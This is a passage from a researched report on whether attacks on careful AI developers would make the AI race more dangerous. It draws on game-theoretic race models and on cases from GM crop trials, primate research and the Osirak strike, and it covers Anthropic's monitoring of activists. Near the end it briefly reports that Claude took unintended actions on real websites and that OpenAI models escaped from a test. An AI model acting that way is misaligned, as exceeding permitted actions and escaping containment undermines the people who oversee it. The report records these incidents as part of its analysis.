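Alder chooses the highest level of safety at which Birch can't win by cutting corners, since taking more risk would gain it nothing. That level is s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

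With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, Alder's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. Birch could win by dropping to a safety level of 0.3, but letting Alder win is worth just as much to Birch (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). If Alder's lead is only 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

These leads are hard to translate into months because nobody knows how much time a real developer would save by abandoning every precaution. A lead of 0.3 is three-tenths of what a team would gain by doing that.

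Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to reduce the gap between first and second place. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. Going from two teams to five then reduces the average gap between the top two from one-third to one-sixth, and raises the average risk of disaster from 67% to 83%.

### Giving the teams different standards

The model supports the argument about attacks only when a setback narrows the gap. If Alder loses 0.2 of its capability, its lead falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the risk doubles. But if it loses 0.6, Birch leads by 0.3 and the risk returns to 40%. A larger setback would make the race safer than it was before the setback, because Birch would be so far ahead that it had no reason to cut corners.

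This happens because each team takes risks only out of fear of the other, so it makes no difference which one leads. The argument about attacks assumes that it does, so the model has to include a careful team.

Suppose Alder refuses to go below a safety level of 0.6, whatever Birch does. If Alder leads by 0.1, Birch can win with a safety level just under 0.5 and has no reason to go lower. Alder loses the race, but the risk is 50% instead of 80%, because its refusal stops the two teams from driving each other's standards down.

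Alder's refusal helps even more once Alder has fallen behind. If Birch leads by 0.1, it can keep its safety level just under 0.7 and still win, so the risk is only about 30%. A careful follower puts less pressure on the leader than a reckless one would. In this version, a setback that puts Alder behind does not reduce safety.

The argument works only if Birch is careless even when nobody is close behind it. Suppose its managers think the danger is exaggerated and never choose a safety level above 0.3. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three versions, with enmity at 0.5.

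| Who leads | Teams with the same standards | Alder never below 0.6 | Alder never below 0.6, Birch never above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder by 0.3 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Alder by 0.1 | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Neither | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Birch by 0.1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Birch by 0.3 | 40% | 10% | 70% |

Only the last column matches the argument. Alder needs a lead of at least 0.3 to win without lowering its standards. If Alder's lead is any smaller, Birch wins and the risk rises to 70%, where it stays however far Alder falls behind.

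So the premise depends at least as much on how careless the rival is as on how careful the leader is. xAI received a failing safety grade, so it may be like the careless Birch. OpenAI and Google are closer to Anthropic in care and capability, so a race among those three looks more like the case in the first column.

In that kind of race, a third team also limits the effect of a setback. Suppose Cedar is 0.1 behind Alder and 0.1 ahead of Birch, and all three have the same standards. Alder's safety level is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If an attack drops Alder to last place, Cedar leads Birch by 0.1 and the risk is still 80%. The leading American companies are so close together that a setback at one would probably leave the other two in much the same race as before.

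### Luck and desperate followers

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number called decisiveness to set how reliably a higher score leads to victory. A team that is ahead by 0.3 after accounting for its precautions wins about 82% of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and more than 99% of the time at 20. As decisiveness increases without limit, the paper's result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

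The more luck matters, the less a team gains by cutting corners, so close rivals keep more of their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States greatly increased its spending on the project and began to put less into safety relative to speed.

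It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But the lead has passed from one developer to another within days, so a small advantage evidently doesn't secure first place for long. If luck matters a lot, narrowing a careful developer's lead would reduce safety less than the 2013 model implies.

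They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by testing its own version of the technology. Both teams then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This seems to describe AI better than a race with a single winner, since several companies build powerful models every year. Who leads also matters less in such a race, because a careless company can cause a disaster from second or third place.

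In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue that close races are not always the most dangerous. They model two countries that can each use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the trailing country is not very capable, the trailing country waits unless it catches up, so closing the gap makes the race more dangerous, as in the 2013 model. But if the countries are very hostile and the trailing one is fairly capable, it may gamble on using the technology early because it sees little other chance of winning. Catching up then lets it be more careful, which reduces the danger.

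An attack could therefore increase or reduce safety. A desperate follower might become less desperate if the attack let it catch up. But if the attack pushed one of two tied rivals into second place, that rival might become desperate, even if it had been careful before.

A laboratory experiment offers weak evidence that people behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. Unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also when their opponent had just chosen it.

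The researchers had not planned to test for an effect of position. The data supported neither of the two hypotheses they registered in advance, which were about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it. The effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a careful company might lower its standards after an attack put it behind.

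### When slowing one company makes everyone safer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the premise among recent models. Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies race through this period in 18 months, each using half of its computing power to make its models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes these starting figures from the AI Futures Project to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate the real risk.

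In this model, if one company cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two slow down a little, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, even though the company's rivals gain a large advantage.

The rivals' response explains only a small part of the improvement. The rest comes from the first company, which was responsible for a third of the danger and now adds almost none. Gan's formula implies that the probability would fall to about 61% even if the rivals kept racing at full speed.

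The companies in Gan's model are equally careful, so each is responsible for a third of the danger. A company with much better safeguards would be responsible for less, and slowing it would remove less. The slowdown is also far more drastic than anything an attack is likely to cause. At such a low level of research, the company would take 69 months to do what had taken it 18. But the result does show that the argument about attacks tends to leave out the danger from the leading company and include only the danger from the companies that move ahead. Someone who thinks Anthropic's models are quite dangerous has to weigh both.

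The effect on safety also depends on where the company's people and money go. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed and increases the risk. If an attack led frightened researchers to leave and start several new companies, the industry would be more fragmented and, in their model, more dangerous. If the researchers all joined an existing rival, the industry would be less fragmented, and the outcome would depend on how careful that rival was.

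### Expectations and secrecy

A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down, and that can depend on what it expects its rival to do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. There is no risk until the more capable firm passes the threshold, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is serious enough, the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they can advance together at the speed of safety research without any risk. A tie can therefore be the safest position in this model, although it is the most dangerous in the 2013 model.

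This works only if each firm expects the other to slow down too. In one example, the leader starts slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial rate of profit, while racing immediately is worth 0.3448 times that rate, so the leader races. This small difference comes from a loss of trust, not from a change in the lead. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing even when its rival is willing to cooperate.

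An attack might make companies more secretive, as *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. If a firm can hide a new model for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

Secrecy looks safer in the older models. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own, safety depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that secrecy about rivals makes a race safer if decisiveness is high and enmity is strong, because teams that are close don't find out that they are. At lower decisiveness, openness is safer. These models therefore don't show in general whether more secrecy after an attack would increase the risk.

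### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

In the 2013 model, the leader uses its whole lead on precautions. When Alder is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and Birch chooses 0.3, so the two end up tied. A real company could instead use its lead to win customers or start on its next AI model sooner.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that safety researchers learn from the AI systems they have, and that a race gives them less time with systems at each level of capability. A lead therefore helps safety most if the company uses it to stay at one level for longer while its researchers study the latest model.

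Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research is designed to provide this kind of time. Two weeks is about 15% of Raschka's latest estimate of the gap between proprietary and Chinese open-weight models, so the wait uses only a small part of Anthropic's lead over those models. But OpenAI and Google may be only weeks behind, so the wait could use up most of Anthropic's lead over them or even exceed it.

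Delaying a model's release does less to slow a race than delaying its use inside the company. For example, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview while the company withheld it from the public. Keeping the model private limited misuse and gave outsiders more time to fix vulnerabilities, but it may also have helped Anthropic extend its lead.

The two clearest delays of autumn 2026 don't show whether a larger lead makes companies more careful. Anthropic postponed its next training run while its model was at the top of the rankings, which fits the premise, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it had no clear lead. Either company might have done the same in a different position.

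Companies' promises are better evidence that leads matter, because the commitments that depend on what competitors do suggest that managers expect to take fewer precautions when a rival is taking few. Their public statements suggest the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. They may have wanted to slow down together because none of them thought their own lead was long enough to slow down alone. They may also have known that supporting a joint slowdown would require nothing of them until somebody arranged one.

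Better safety work can reduce risk less than expected, because companies can respond by going faster. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power leads them to increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%. If the companies also followed a common limit on capability research, the probability would be about 4%.

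If leaders now use only a small part of their lead for safety, losing some of it may reduce safety very little. A company that is three months ahead and waits two weeks before using a new model could lose a month and still have time to wait. The loss would matter more if the company had been saving its lead for later, when its models were more dangerous and it might want to stop for several months, as Alexander hoped a careful leader would.

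## What attacks on open and regulated work did in other fields

Models of a race treat an attack as lost time, but attacks can also change where people do the work and how much of it outsiders can see. Displacement happens when an activity moves to another place or organisation after someone attacks or restricts it. In target substitution, attackers switch to a different target while the work stays where it is. If displaced work tends to end up with people who take less care, attacks on careful AI developers would do more damage than the loss of a few months' lead.

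Crop science, animal research and nuclear technology each provide a case of attacks on work that was unusually open or closely supervised. The people who studied these cases were not writing about AI, so any comparison with AI developers is this report's analogy.

### Crop trials on public registers

Scientists have to plant a genetically modified (GM) crop in a field to find out how it behaves outdoors. European Union law requires governments to record the locations of these field trials in public registers, so that people can find out what is growing nearby. Opponents of GM crops can also use the registers to find the trials.

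Marcel Kuntz, a research director at the French research organisation CNRS, listed more than 70 acts of vandalism against academic or government GM research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. Most of the experiments were field tests of the crops' safety, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010). The vandals were destroying evidence about the risks that worried many opponents of GM crops. But ISAAA promotes biotech crops. Kuntz's list also can't show whether public trials suffered more than commercial ones, because it covers only public research.

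Some attackers seem to have preferred public research. Discover's *Seeds of Conflict* describes wrecked potato trials in Germany that university biology departments had sponsored with public money, years before any commercial use. Kerstin Schmidt, who runs the company biovativ, believed the aim was "to weaken research in Germany". Complying with the rules did not prevent attacks either. After vandals destroyed a trial of GM oilseed rape in Belgium, the European research commissioner pointed out that the Belgian authorities had approved it and it complied fully with the law (Times Higher Education's *Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin* (2002)).

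Opponents of GM crops even helped guide one French trial, a test of GM grapevines at Colmar by INRA, the national agricultural research institute. In August 2010, 65 activists, only one of them a winegrower, uprooted the vines. It was the second time someone had destroyed the trial. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond*, a paper about the project, concludes that a small part of the public will always refuse such a dialogue, but allows that the violence may also have been a demand to be heard. After an appeal court ruled on the case, French research bodies warned in a statement published by Inserm, the medical research institute, that the law no longer guaranteed protection for experiments like this.

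France's last GM field trial was in 2013. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody has applied to start another, and that some French researchers and companies have had to move their trials to countries such as Britain and Argentina.

It is much less clear that vandals caused the move. Ricroch and colleagues, who include Kuntz himself, give more weight to politics and the market. They describe the end of German trials in 2017 as a political choice by a government opposed to GM crops. Large German companies had already moved their research centres out of the European Union because its consumers rejected the products. In Italy, a hostile public debate led governments and companies to cut research funding to nothing. The causes of an earlier fall in trial applications across Europe were also disputed. GMWatch's *Fewer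 GM crop trials in Europe* (2012) reports that the industry blamed rigid rules, while others credited "choice and sense".

Britain was also one of the four countries on Kuntz's list, so a trial moved there could still be vandalized. French farmers planted more GM maize while activists were destroying fields of it. *The history of GM crops in Italy* gives the area as about 493 hectares in 2005 and 21,200 in 2007. The French government later banned the crop.

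Vandals may still have somewhat influenced what governments and scientists were willing to do. In the Netherlands, fear of protests blocked field trials even though the government and parliament generally favoured GM crops. A plant scientist who saw vandals wreck trials at the British research station Rothamsted in the late 1990s recalls in *How to eat an idea* how disturbing it was when campaigners threatened a wheat trial there in 2012. But public dislike of GM food would have pushed politicians in the same direction without any vandalism, and nobody has separated the two effects.

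AI developers' safety reports are only a rough parallel to the registers, which give the locations of fields. A safety report describes how a model behaves, and a developer can publish every test result without revealing where its staff work.

Crop trials are also easier to destroy and to move than frontier AI. Pulling up a vine destroys the experiment, whereas a company can keep copies of a model's weights. Moving a trial takes seed, a field and a permit, but moving a training run takes an enormous number of chips, and most of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. The French trials that went to Britain were also still regulated, under Britain's own rules for GM trials.

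Switzerland kept its crop trials in the country by protecting them. Scientists there grow experimental barley, maize and wheat on dedicated, fenced sites, so each research group doesn't have to pay for its own security. AI companies have far more money than plant scientists and would probably pay for more protection long before considering a move abroad.

### A laboratory that moved to Shanghai

Both the research and the researchers moved in the case of Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist who studies perception. He became a director of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, in 1996. In September 2014, animal rights activists began a campaign against his research on monkeys, using footage from inside the laboratory. His employer, the Max Planck Society (2015), described the footage as selectively edited and partly out of context.

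In May 2015, the society announced that Logothetis would finish the primate experiments he already had permission for and then work only with rodents. It said it regretted his decision. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics press release *Forschungsausrichtung von Nikos Logothetis am Max-Planck-Institut für biologische Kybernetik* attributes the change to personal reasons and states that rats cannot replace primates in research on cognition.

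Nearly five years later he announced that he was moving his research programme to China. Several colleagues and their families were going too, according to Speaking of Research's *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020). Since 2021 he has co-directed a new primate research centre in Shanghai, according to Leopoldina's *Prof. Dr. Nikos K. Logothetis*. So a well-known German laboratory gave up its primate work, and its leader resumed it in China with some of the same people.

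Both sides of the dispute connect the move with public pressure, but they disagree about whether he was escaping harassment or accountability. Speaking of Research, which defends animal experiments, describes the campaign as background to his departure. In *German Experimenter Dumps Ethics, Will Test on Live Monkey Brains in China*, an article for the campaign group PETA, Toliver accuses him of trying to "dodge public scrutiny".

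He may also have left because he felt that his employer had let him down. In August 2018, the main neuroscience societies of the United States and Europe jointly criticised the Max Planck Society for how it had treated him, according to the news page of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. Speaking of Research dates the campaign from 2014 to 2018, so it had ended more than a year before he announced the move. But without the campaign, he might never have fallen out with his employer.

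Shanghai also had a lot to offer. The new centre had a newly built campus, and in January 2021 it was recruiting scientists, engineers and technicians in several fields (Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recruitment of Infrastructure Personnel at The International Center for Primate Brain Research* (2021)). Its other co-director, Mu-ming Poo, already led a Shanghai institute that had become famous in 2018 for cloning monkeys. Someone who wanted to study primate brains might have found this attractive even without a campaign.

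One laboratory's case doesn't show that European campaigns have driven primate research in general to China. China was building up the field for its own reasons, so some of the growth there would have happened whatever activists did in Germany. It is also hard to say whether the monkeys are worse off. German campaigners have less chance of seeing inside a laboratory in Shanghai, but that doesn't show how its staff treat the animals.

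Colleagues followed Logothetis, which is the most relevant detail for AI. If threats drove a respected researcher out of a careful AI company, part of a team might go too, and the company would lose people used to working together. They would be unlikely to go to China, though. An AI researcher in San Francisco can join a rival without moving. Chinese developers also have far fewer chips to offer, so the better equipment that may have drawn Logothetis to Shanghai would mostly keep AI researchers in the United States. Researchers who grew up in China and have family there could be more drawn to China.

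The campaign against Logothetis also relied on publicity, so it is closer to Alexander's case about shaming companies than to an attack on a building. It worked against a man and an institution that cared about their reputations. People who fear for their safety might leave faster, or might accept more protection instead.

### A reactor under inspection

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq, before it started operating. The Israeli government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a nuclear weapon. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to build such weapons and allowed inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check its reactors.

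Osirak was closely supervised. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), explains that French technicians were always at the site and reported daily, while IAEA inspectors were due to visit every two to four weeks. Secretly making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods into and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used more fuel than ordinary research. France supplied the fuel, so it would have noticed and could have stopped deliveries.

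But Osirak was a dangerous project under good supervision, which makes it quite different from an AI developer that wants to be careful. In 1975, Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase of the reactor the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build one.

After the strike, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam brought back the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to work in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the treaty. Inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while the programme continued at sites they were not inspecting.

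Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, attributes a larger effect to the strike than Reiter does. Using new Iraqi sources, she finds that it triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her account, saying that the earlier work was basically drifting and that political support for it was "inconsistent at best". This is hard to reconcile with the order that Reiter describes, unless Saddam gave it and then did little to enforce it.

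Braut-Hegghammer calls the strike's effects mixed. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower than making plutonium, and the new programme was very inefficient. Even so, she judges that Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the strike the most developed. Tamsett argues that the switch to uranium was decisive, because Iraq ran into supply and engineering problems it could not solve and had no bomb by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett greatly overestimates what Iraq lost. Tamsett assumes that Osirak could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, but the CIA estimated one kilogram and Israel eight, and a bomb needs at least five. Inspectors would probably have prevented Iraq from using even that. Reiter adds that by 1991 Iraq's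 scientists had still not worked out how to design a usable weapon with either material. If he is right, the lack of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 is poor evidence that the strike worked.

Another objection is that Saddam had reason to want a bomb whether or not anyone attacked his reactor. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) argue that he wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes, hoping they would deter Israel from using its own so that he could start a conventional war. The strike may still have made him pursue a bomb harder, and Reiter quotes him telling Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israeli aggression.

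In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a strike's effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has only begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive and may struggle to find suppliers, while one that already has the technology can rebuild faster and its officials have more invested in continuing. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis because there have been very few such strikes.

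A leading AI company resembles the advanced country, because its staff would still know how to build a model after losing a building. But it lacks Iraq's main reason for trying harder after an attack. Saddam could hope that a bomb would deter Israel, but a better AI model wouldn't deter someone from setting fire to the company's offices. A company also has to sell its products to pay for its chips, so it can't work in secret as Iraq's programme did, though a government AI programme could.

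Osirak is better evidence about secrecy than about who leads a race, because the same government continued the work but inspectors could see less of it. AI companies could reduce outside scrutiny more easily than Iraq did. Much of the outside testing of their models is voluntary, so a company could end it without deceiving anybody or breaking a treaty.

More recently, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed facilities (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never allowed it to inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the agency that the two could not discuss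 monitoring while Iran faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

That may be a convenient excuse, since Iran had been restricting inspections for years before the bombing. Supporters can also point out that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, which may matter more than the lost access. It is hard to judge which matters more without knowing what Iran has done since, and Iran is keeping out the inspectors who could find out.

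### Openness after attacks

Institutions that become secretive after an attack can become open again. Around the turn of the century, British animal researchers faced arson, threats and harassment, and many institutions said as little as possible about their work. In 2014, 72 organisations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in the UK. They promised to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, to tell the media and the public more, and to report their progress every year. Many have since published the number of animals they use, and some have put virtual tours of their laboratories online.

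The violence of the early 2000s has not returned, which suggests that laboratories can explain their work publicly without provoking more. But the concordat did not end it. Parliament passed a law against intimidating animal research organisations in 2005, and in 2009 a court jailed leaders of the most aggressive campaign. The worst was over by 2014, which may be why so many organisations were willing to sign.

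The British promises also concern the research and do not require anyone to publish a scientist's home address. Europe's crop registers are riskier because they reveal where the crops are. After vandals destroyed a small experimental vineyard in Italy, the country's seed association complained that people were using information published for transparency to cause damage, according to the trade magazine Seed World.

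AI developers could follow the British example by keeping personal details private while publishing safety tests and letting in outside evaluators. So far there is little sign that the attack of April 2026 has stopped them from being open. Six months later, Anthropic published its account of how Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, even though it made the company look bad. OpenAI gave outside investigators limited access after its models escaped from a test in July, but a company has many reasons other than fear of violence to limit an investigation into its own accident.

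### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

Anthropic's security work has drawn a different kind of criticism. In September 2026, the investigative reporter Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that the company was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He based this on job advertisements and a podcast interview with Anthropic's security managers. The managers described following protests near the company's executives. One said he wanted to move from reacting to events to predicting and preventing them, which Boguslaw calls a "pre-crime" approach.

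An August job advertisement was for an analyst to investigate threats to the company, including activism, terrorism, crime and hostile governments. The wording doesn't make clear whether the analyst would watch only activists who seem dangerous or also peaceful critics.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. A Turkish report on the story, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), says the company rejects the claims. In July, Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

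Anthropic faces real threats, including the man who arrived in April with an executive's name on an envelope. It also reported a user who had made threatening remarks about its chief executive to Claude. The user later told a newspaper he had been joking. Anthropic would not show the police his messages, citing its own policy. Boguslaw objects that the company reported someone for his words and then withheld the evidence, though handing over private conversations would have raised objections too.

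Critics see the monitoring as a way to avoid the public. Common Dreams quotes the technology journalist Brian Merchant mocking a company that needs a surveillance system to keep its executives away from people. Boguslaw contrasts the monitoring with Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Watching for protests outside a company's own meetings is on a much smaller scale than spying on a nation. But peaceful critics may become less willing to talk to a company if they think it keeps files on them. This would matter more at a careful developer, whose staff are more likely to know such critics and listen to them.

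Anthropic was already monitoring protests before the April attack, when few people had heard of violence against AI developers. In the podcast, which came out in 2025, one manager described an incident from the year before. The new job suggests that threats may have led the company to expand the system.

Boguslaw also worries about proposals for the US government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. He expects this to give companies more intelligence from federal agencies and more influence over whom those agencies regard as a threat. Officials might then treat peaceful opponents of AI as extremists. Further attacks would make the classification easier to justify, and frontier developers could end up closer to the security services without relocating their work.

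## Whether the argument also counts against lawful limits, and what it lacks as a moral reason

The four premises concern any harm to careful developers, violent or not, and lawful actions can harm them too. Protesters gather outside offices they can find, and lawyers sue well-known companies that can pay. Employees who resign over safety mostly leave companies that hired people who care about it, and a national law applies only to companies in one country. A critic can therefore say that the argument proves too much, because if it rules out firebombs, it also seems to rule out lawsuits, which most people who oppose firebombs accept.

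This objection is hard to dismiss, because Alexander's 2022 essay was about lawful pressure in the first place.

### Katja Grace's reply to Alexander

Grace answered him that December in her essay for AI Impacts. Her first guess about whether anyone should try to slow AI down was "probably", and she thought people were rejecting the idea without examining it. She found three reasons against it in Alexander's essay: holding back would mean losing an arms race, the whole world could not coordinate, and criticism would turn friends in the AI companies into enemies.

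Grace doubted that AI development is an arms race. In her model of an ordinary arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player with more weapons takes ten units from the other. She then changed the game so that building might destroy everything. If it does, both players lose ten units, no matter who built. The table gives the first player's average result.

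| | No risk of destruction | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first player builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the second player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

These payoffs imply that, whatever the other player does, building is better when the risk of destruction is below 45% and worse when it is above 90%. At 50%, the best choice is to copy the other player, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

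Grace acknowledges that she made the numbers up. They show that a rival's progress isn't automatically a reason to hurry, but this applies mainly to people who think the risk is high. In a survey she cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, and at that level building is still the better choice in her game.

In another of her models, AI that its makers fail to align has a lower chance of causing doom (7%), the rival spends everything on speed, and half of any safety work also benefits the rival. More surprisingly, the best choice is still to spend everything on safety and let the rival win, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of coming first. But this works only if the rival uses the research, and a company that thinks the danger is imaginary might not.

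Grace replied that coordination rarely takes a world government. Without any explicit agreement, many countries have held back from cloning people or editing babies' genes, and China imprisoned a scientist who did edit babies' genes. She added that if China is all that stops the United States from restraining its companies, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. The comparison with cloning is a bit generous, though, because AI developers already have large businesses to protect, which cloning companies never had.

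She objected most to the idea that criticism would betray the safety movement's friends. She argued that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking them for caution is not an attack on them, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else. If companies cut off their critics in response, she would call that punishment. She also pointed out that people outside the AI safety community can press for a slowdown without straining its friendships. She seems right about who would be to blame, but this doesn't answer Alexander's practical worry, because a company that stops funding its safety team does the same damage whether or not we call it punishment.

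Grace suspected that people avoid the subject partly because "slowing down AI" makes them think of terrorism or a utopian global agreement. She listed less dramatic options, including persuading funders to stop, moving researchers to less dangerous projects, agreeing on precautions in advance and limiting the supply of chips. These options would affect quite different sets of companies, which matters a great deal for the objection.

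### Limits on everyone, on one country and on the willing

A measure that binds every developer need not hurt careful ones. Suppose again that Alder finishes in January 2028 and tests for four months, while Birch finishes in July and tests for two weeks. If a treaty requires everybody to test for four months, Alder still releases in May, but Birch has to wait until November. Alder's lead grows from two and a half months to six.

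A legal rule can require what careful companies already do, so that most of the burden falls on the others, and a company can avoid the penalty by complying. An attack can't shift the burden this way, and testing its models properly won't protect a company from one.

Yudkowsky wants a much stricter rule. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes a draft treaty from his organisation that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Because the treaty would stop both the leaders and their followers, the argument about careful developers does not count against it, provided that it covers everyone in practice. A government that secretly continued its own programme would gain from everyone else's restraint.

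Measures that bind one country are easier to get. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. It adds that frontier AI depends on a very specific chip supply chain, which gives governments some leverage abroad.

Within its own borders, a national law has the same advantage as a treaty. An American law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI alike, so it need not favour the careless ones among them. But it could favour careless companies in other countries. If Birch is in another country and Alder's government requires eight months of tests, Alder can't release its model until September, and Birch's barely tested model comes out first. The argument counts against that law, but not against one that requires only the four months of tests Alder had already planned.

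Governments can also extend a national rule beyond their borders. Yudkowsky recalls telling supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. The supporters later added to their proposal a ban on exporting data-centre chips to countries without similar rules. He isn't sure his remark was the reason.

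A lawful measure can still treat developers unequally. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 applied to no other company. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, the argument also counted against that order, though it would have to be weighed against whatever danger the officials saw in the models.

The objection is right about measures that bind only those who accept them, such as a voluntary pause or a resignation over safety. Anyone who uses the argument against violence has to accept that it also counts against these measures, as Anthropic does when it explains why it won't pause alone. But other reasons may outweigh it. A resignation that alarms the public might help bring about a law that binds everyone, and someone who believes a company is about to cause a disaster may be right not to work there.

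Protests and lawsuits don't fit neatly into this scheme, because campaigners may want to restrain more companies than the one they put pressure on. Pause AI, a protest group, might gather outside one company's office, but it mainly asks for an international pause that China also joins. A lawsuit names a particular defendant, often a famous one, but its success depends on what the defendant did. This gives a careful company some protection, and a ruling also warns the defendant's competitors.

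*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that an attack meant to frighten governments into a treaty would instead make one less likely. China's government does not tolerate violence by private groups, so it would probably stop talking to any movement associated with such violence. Krueger, in *You Can't Trust Violence*, expects governments to start treating AI as a security matter, which would make international cooperation much harder. Nobody has tested either prediction, but it is hard to see why an attack on an American company would make China more willing to sign a treaty.

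### Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

National laws have drawn the most debate, usually over the warning that safety rules will give China the lead. Alexander disputed this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (late 2025). He had once worried that hostility would slow the careful companies, but here he concluded that the rules then under discussion would cost far too little to matter.

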